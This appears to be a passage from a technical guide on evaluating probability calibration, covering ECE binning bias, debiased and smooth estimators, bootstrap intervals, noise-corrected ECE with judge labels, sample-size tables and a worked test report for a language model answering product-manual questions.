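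Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide real errors. Hanada and Futami give an extreme example in which half of the predictions are 25%, half are 75%, and every answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The true calibration error is 25 points, but the estimate from a single bin is zero. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived bounds on the total bias and found the number of bins that minimises them. This number grows with the cube root of the test set's size. Using the cube root itself, as Hanada and Futami do in one simulation, gives 8 bins for 500 answers and 17 for 5,000.

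### What other measures add

Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so no bin depends on just two or three. They also adapt to calibration maps whose predictions cluster. The 2020 paper on bias proposes a rule for choosing the number of bins, which adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The rule helps with badly calibrated models. For perfectly calibrated models, the best number is four or fewer, and the rule often gives a different number.

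Debiased estimators subtract the part of the error that chance would produce. They work with squared gaps, for which the subtraction is simple. Let r = C − p for each answer. For a bin with n_k answers, the estimate is

$$\frac{\bigl(\sum r_i\bigr)^2-\sum r_i^2}{n_k(n_k-1)}$$

Suppose a bin has 50 answers, all with a prediction of 70%, and 32 are correct. The gap is 6 points, or 0.0036 when squared, while the debiased estimate of the squared gap is (9 − 11.7)/2,450 = −0.0011. A negative value means the gap is smaller than chance alone typically produces. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses this correction and adds a confidence interval. When a map is miscalibrated, the width of the bins still causes a small bias.

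Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby predictions, so a tiny change in one prediction can no longer move an answer into another bin. The width of the average is set from the data. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the same smoothing for their reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against predicted probability. They also report the average of p − C, which has no upward bias and shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) warns that smooth ECE keeps the main drawbacks of ordinary ECE, and proposes a measure of how useful the probabilities are for decisions.

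A reliability diagram is more informative with bands that show where 95% of the points would fall if the map were calibrated. One point outside its band is weak evidence of miscalibration, because with ten bins a perfectly calibrated map has a 40% chance of at least one such point.

Bootstrap intervals come from repeatedly resampling the test answers with replacement and recomputing the metric each time. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses 1,000 resamples, the same ones for every method, so the comparison is paired. It notes that an interval may not contain the original estimate. This happens because resampling adds chance variation to that already in the test set, and both raise ECE. For the perfect map with 500 answers, the true ECE is zero, the original estimate averages 4.4 points, and the resampled ECEs would average about 6.3. Resampling does not raise the average Brier score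 or log loss.

When a test set has several answers per question, resampling for a confidence interval has to draw whole questions. For example, if there are 500 questions with five answers each, and the correctness of two answers to the same question has a correlation of 0.6, the 2,500 answers give an accuracy estimate about as precise as 735 independent answers would. Resampling individual answers would make the interval little more than half as wide as it should be.

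Statistical tests can check whether chance could explain the observed gaps. A simple test keeps the predictions, randomly labels each answer correct with its predicted probability, and computes the ECE using these artificial labels. After a thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial ECEs at or above the real one. Another test divides each bin's squared gap by the gap's expected variance and compares the sum over all bins with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per bin.

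Passing such a test is weak evidence when the test set is small. With 100 answers, a test of the average prediction misses overconfidence of 10 percentage points about 40% of the time. With 20,000 answers, it usually detects a gap of one point, which few users would care about. Reporting the size of the gap with an interval is more useful.

### A flattened map that wins on ECE

Srey and colleagues argue that ECE and AUC together allow a fairer evaluation than ECE alone, because an AUC of 0.5 reveals a constant prediction. But a calibration map can make its predictions nearly constant and still keep their order, which leaves the AUC unchanged. Here are 500 invented test answers in five groups of 100, with the outputs of two maps.

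| Group | Correct | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 25% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 42 | 45% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 58 | 55% | 58.0% |
| 4 | 78 | 75% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 90 | 85% | 59.0% |

With ten equal-width bins, all of map B's predictions fall between 50% and 60%. They average 58%, which is exactly the overall accuracy.

| | ECE, equal-width bins | AUC | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 3.4 points | 0.78 | 0.185 | 0.552 |
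| Map B | 0 | 0.78 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Always 58% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.244 | 0.680 |

Map B matches or beats map A on ECE and AUC, yet it assigns a probability of 57% to answers that are correct 22% of the time. Its Brier score and log loss are barely better than those of the constant prediction. Map A's ECE is no reason for concern, because a perfectly calibrated map with the same predictions would have an expected ECE of 3.5 points here.

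Five equal-mass bins would also show that map B is miscalibrated, with an ECE of 20.2 points. They would not detect the problem with a map that gave every answer exactly the same probability. A proper scoring rule penalizes both maps, so it should be the main metric, with ECE and a reliability diagram as diagnostics.

### How many answers to test

The number of test questions needed depends on what the test is meant to show. The figures below assume that answers are independent. They also assume an average p(1 − p) of about 0.2, except in rows that give the accuracy.

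| Aim | Test answers |
|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between average prediction and accuracy to within 5 points | 310 |
| Estimate the same gap to within 3 points | 850 |
| Estimate the accuracy of one bin to within 10 points, if it is near 80% | 60 in that bin |
| Show that the true map beats the base rate, if accuracy rises steadily from 30% to 70% | 270 |
| Tell the true map from one that is typically 5 points off | 1,300 |

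The last two rows compare both maps by their Brier scores on the same answers. They list the number of test answers at which the expected difference equals two standard errors. A test set of that size detects the difference about half of the time, and one twice as large detects it about 80% of the time. Most comparisons between two sensible maps therefore need more than a thousand test answers, while a few hundred can show that a map is useful at all.

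### Noise-corrected ECE

Sometimes the test set has only judge labels. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, a perfectly calibrated map with evenly spread predictions appears to be 8.3 points off, however many labels the judge provides. Hanada and Futami remove this error with the corrected labels described earlier, U = (A − a)/(b − a), which equal the true label on average. Their noise-corrected ECE is

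$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{NC}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar U_k-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

where Ū_k is the average corrected label in bin k (with several judges, U is the weighted average of their corrected labels).

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the estimate differs from the true calibration error by no more than

$$L\,h+\frac{1}{\hat b-\hat a}\sqrt{\frac{2\,(K\log 2+\log(2/\eta))}{n}}+\frac{\max(|\hat a-a|,\,|\hat b-b|)}{\hat b-\hat a}$$

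This version is for one judge. The term Lh is the binning error, where h is the width of the widest bin and L limits how quickly the map's error changes with the prediction. The middle term is the sampling error. The remaining term comes from mistakes in the estimated error rates, and more test answers don't reduce it.

The bound is loose. With ten bins, 5,000 test answers and the judge above, the sampling term is 9.3 points at 95% confidence, and an error of 0.05 in either rate adds another 7 points. One also cannot turn the bound into a confidence interval, because the true a and b are unknown.

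The simulations give a better idea of typical errors. Three simulated annotators with error rates between 6% and 18% labelled 8,000 examples, and Hanada and Futami estimated those error rates from the labels alone. They used either half of the examples for the rates and the other half for the ECE, or all of them for both. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over 200 repetitions.

| True ECE | Average error, separate halves | Average error, all examples for both |
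|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 1.34 |
| 9.0 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

In all three cases, reusing the examples worked better than splitting them. This result applies only to estimating the judges' error rates once the map and bins are fixed. It doesn't justify testing a map on the labels used to fit it.

The bias is largest when the map is perfectly calibrated, for the same reason as with ordinary ECE, and dividing by the judge gap increases it. With this judge, 500 test answers and evenly spread predictions, a perfectly calibrated map would have a measured calibration error of about 7.3 points, compared with 4.4 with true labels.

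The estimate is therefore unsuitable for choosing between good maps. The simulation in which Hanada and Futami also fitted maps to true labels shows this, even with 4,000 test examples:

| Map | ECE, true labels | Noise-corrected ECE | Log loss, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt, fitted on true labels | 0.61 | 2.28 | 0.356 |
| Platt, fitted on corrected labels | 0.97 | 2.25 | 0.357 |
| Binning, fitted on corrected labels | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.369 |

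Noise-corrected ECE ranks the three in the reverse of their true order, although the differences are tiny. Applying the correction to a proper scoring rule avoids the upward bias. For the Brier score, this means averaging U(1 − p)² + (1 − U)p², which has the same expected value as the Brier score with true labels if a and b are right.

Noise-corrected ECE is much more useful for detecting large errors. On the photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10N, it came close to the ECE measured with the reference labels.

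| | ECE, reference labels | ECE, human responses | Noise-corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Binning, fitted on uncorrected responses | 4.4 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Binning, fitted on corrected responses | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

Noise-corrected ECE relies on the same assumptions as the corrected labels. The judges' error rates must not depend on the score, and estimating those rates without true labels also requires judges that err independently, at least one of which does better than chance. With the judge described earlier that favours high-scoring answers, a perfectly calibrated map would have a noise-corrected ECE of 13 points. A few hundred human labels in the test set are a safer basis for a decision.

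### A worked test report

In this invented example, a company uses a language model to answer staff questions about its product manuals and wants to send some answers without review.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | Send an answer without review if its probability is at least 80% |
| Requirement | The 95% interval for the accuracy of those answers must lie above 80% |
| Raw score | Share of five sampled answers that agree with the one given |
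| Calibration set | 240 questions, one answer each, with human labels, used to choose the score and fit every map |
| Test set | 600 other questions, one from each group of related questions |
| Test labels | Two people label each answer, and a third settles disagreements |
| Fixed beforehand | Platt scaling as the main map, Brier score as the main metric, one bin for each value of the score |
| Unreadable answers | Count as wrong, with full agreement (none occurred) |

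The fitted Platt map is σ(4.19s − 2.48). It uses s instead of its log-odds because an agreement of 100% has infinite log-odds. The test gives these results:

| Samples that agree | Answers | Predicted | Correct | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 60 | 16% | 13 (22%) | 13–34% |
| 2 of 5 | 96 | 31% | 27 (28%) | 20–38% |
| 3 of 5 | 114 | 51% | 62 (54%) | 45–63% |
| 4 of 5 | 130 | 71% | 88 (68%) | 59–75% |
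| 5 of 5 | 200 | 85% | 173 (86.5%) | 81–91% |

Every prediction lies inside its interval. The average prediction is 60.0% and the accuracy is 60.5%, a difference of 0.5 points with a margin of error of 3.4 points. The chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.64, so gaps this large would often arise by chance.

| Map | ECE, points | AUC | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 10.3 | 0.77 | 0.195 | infinite |
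| Base rate | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.239 | 0.671 |
| Platt | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.184 | 0.549 |
| Isotonic | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.183 | 0.548 |

The base-rate predictor has the lowest ECE, as expected. Platt scaling's ECE of 2.9 points is about what a perfectly calibrated map would get with the same predictions. Its Brier score is 0.055 lower (better) than the base-rate predictor's, with a 95% interval of 0.039 to 0.071. Isotonic regression is ahead of Platt scaling by 0.0004, with a standard error of 0.0012, which doesn't justify changing the map chosen beforehand. The raw score has an infinite log loss because it gives 27 wrong answers a 100% probability of being correct.

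These results are specific to this fitted map. With other calibration sets of 240 questions, Platt scaling's highest output would range from about 77% to 90%, and if it were below 80%, the rule would send nothing.

The company can send the answers on which all five samples agree, a third of the total. Reviewing the rest would catch 210 of the 237 wrong answers. Applying the same 80% threshold to the raw agreement would have sent 330 answers, of which 79% were correct, too few to meet the requirement. Although 86.5% of the sent answers were correct, the test does not support a promise of 85% accuracy. If accuracy stayed at 86.5%, the lower end of the interval would reach 85% only with about 2,000 unanimous answers, which would require about 6,000 test questions.
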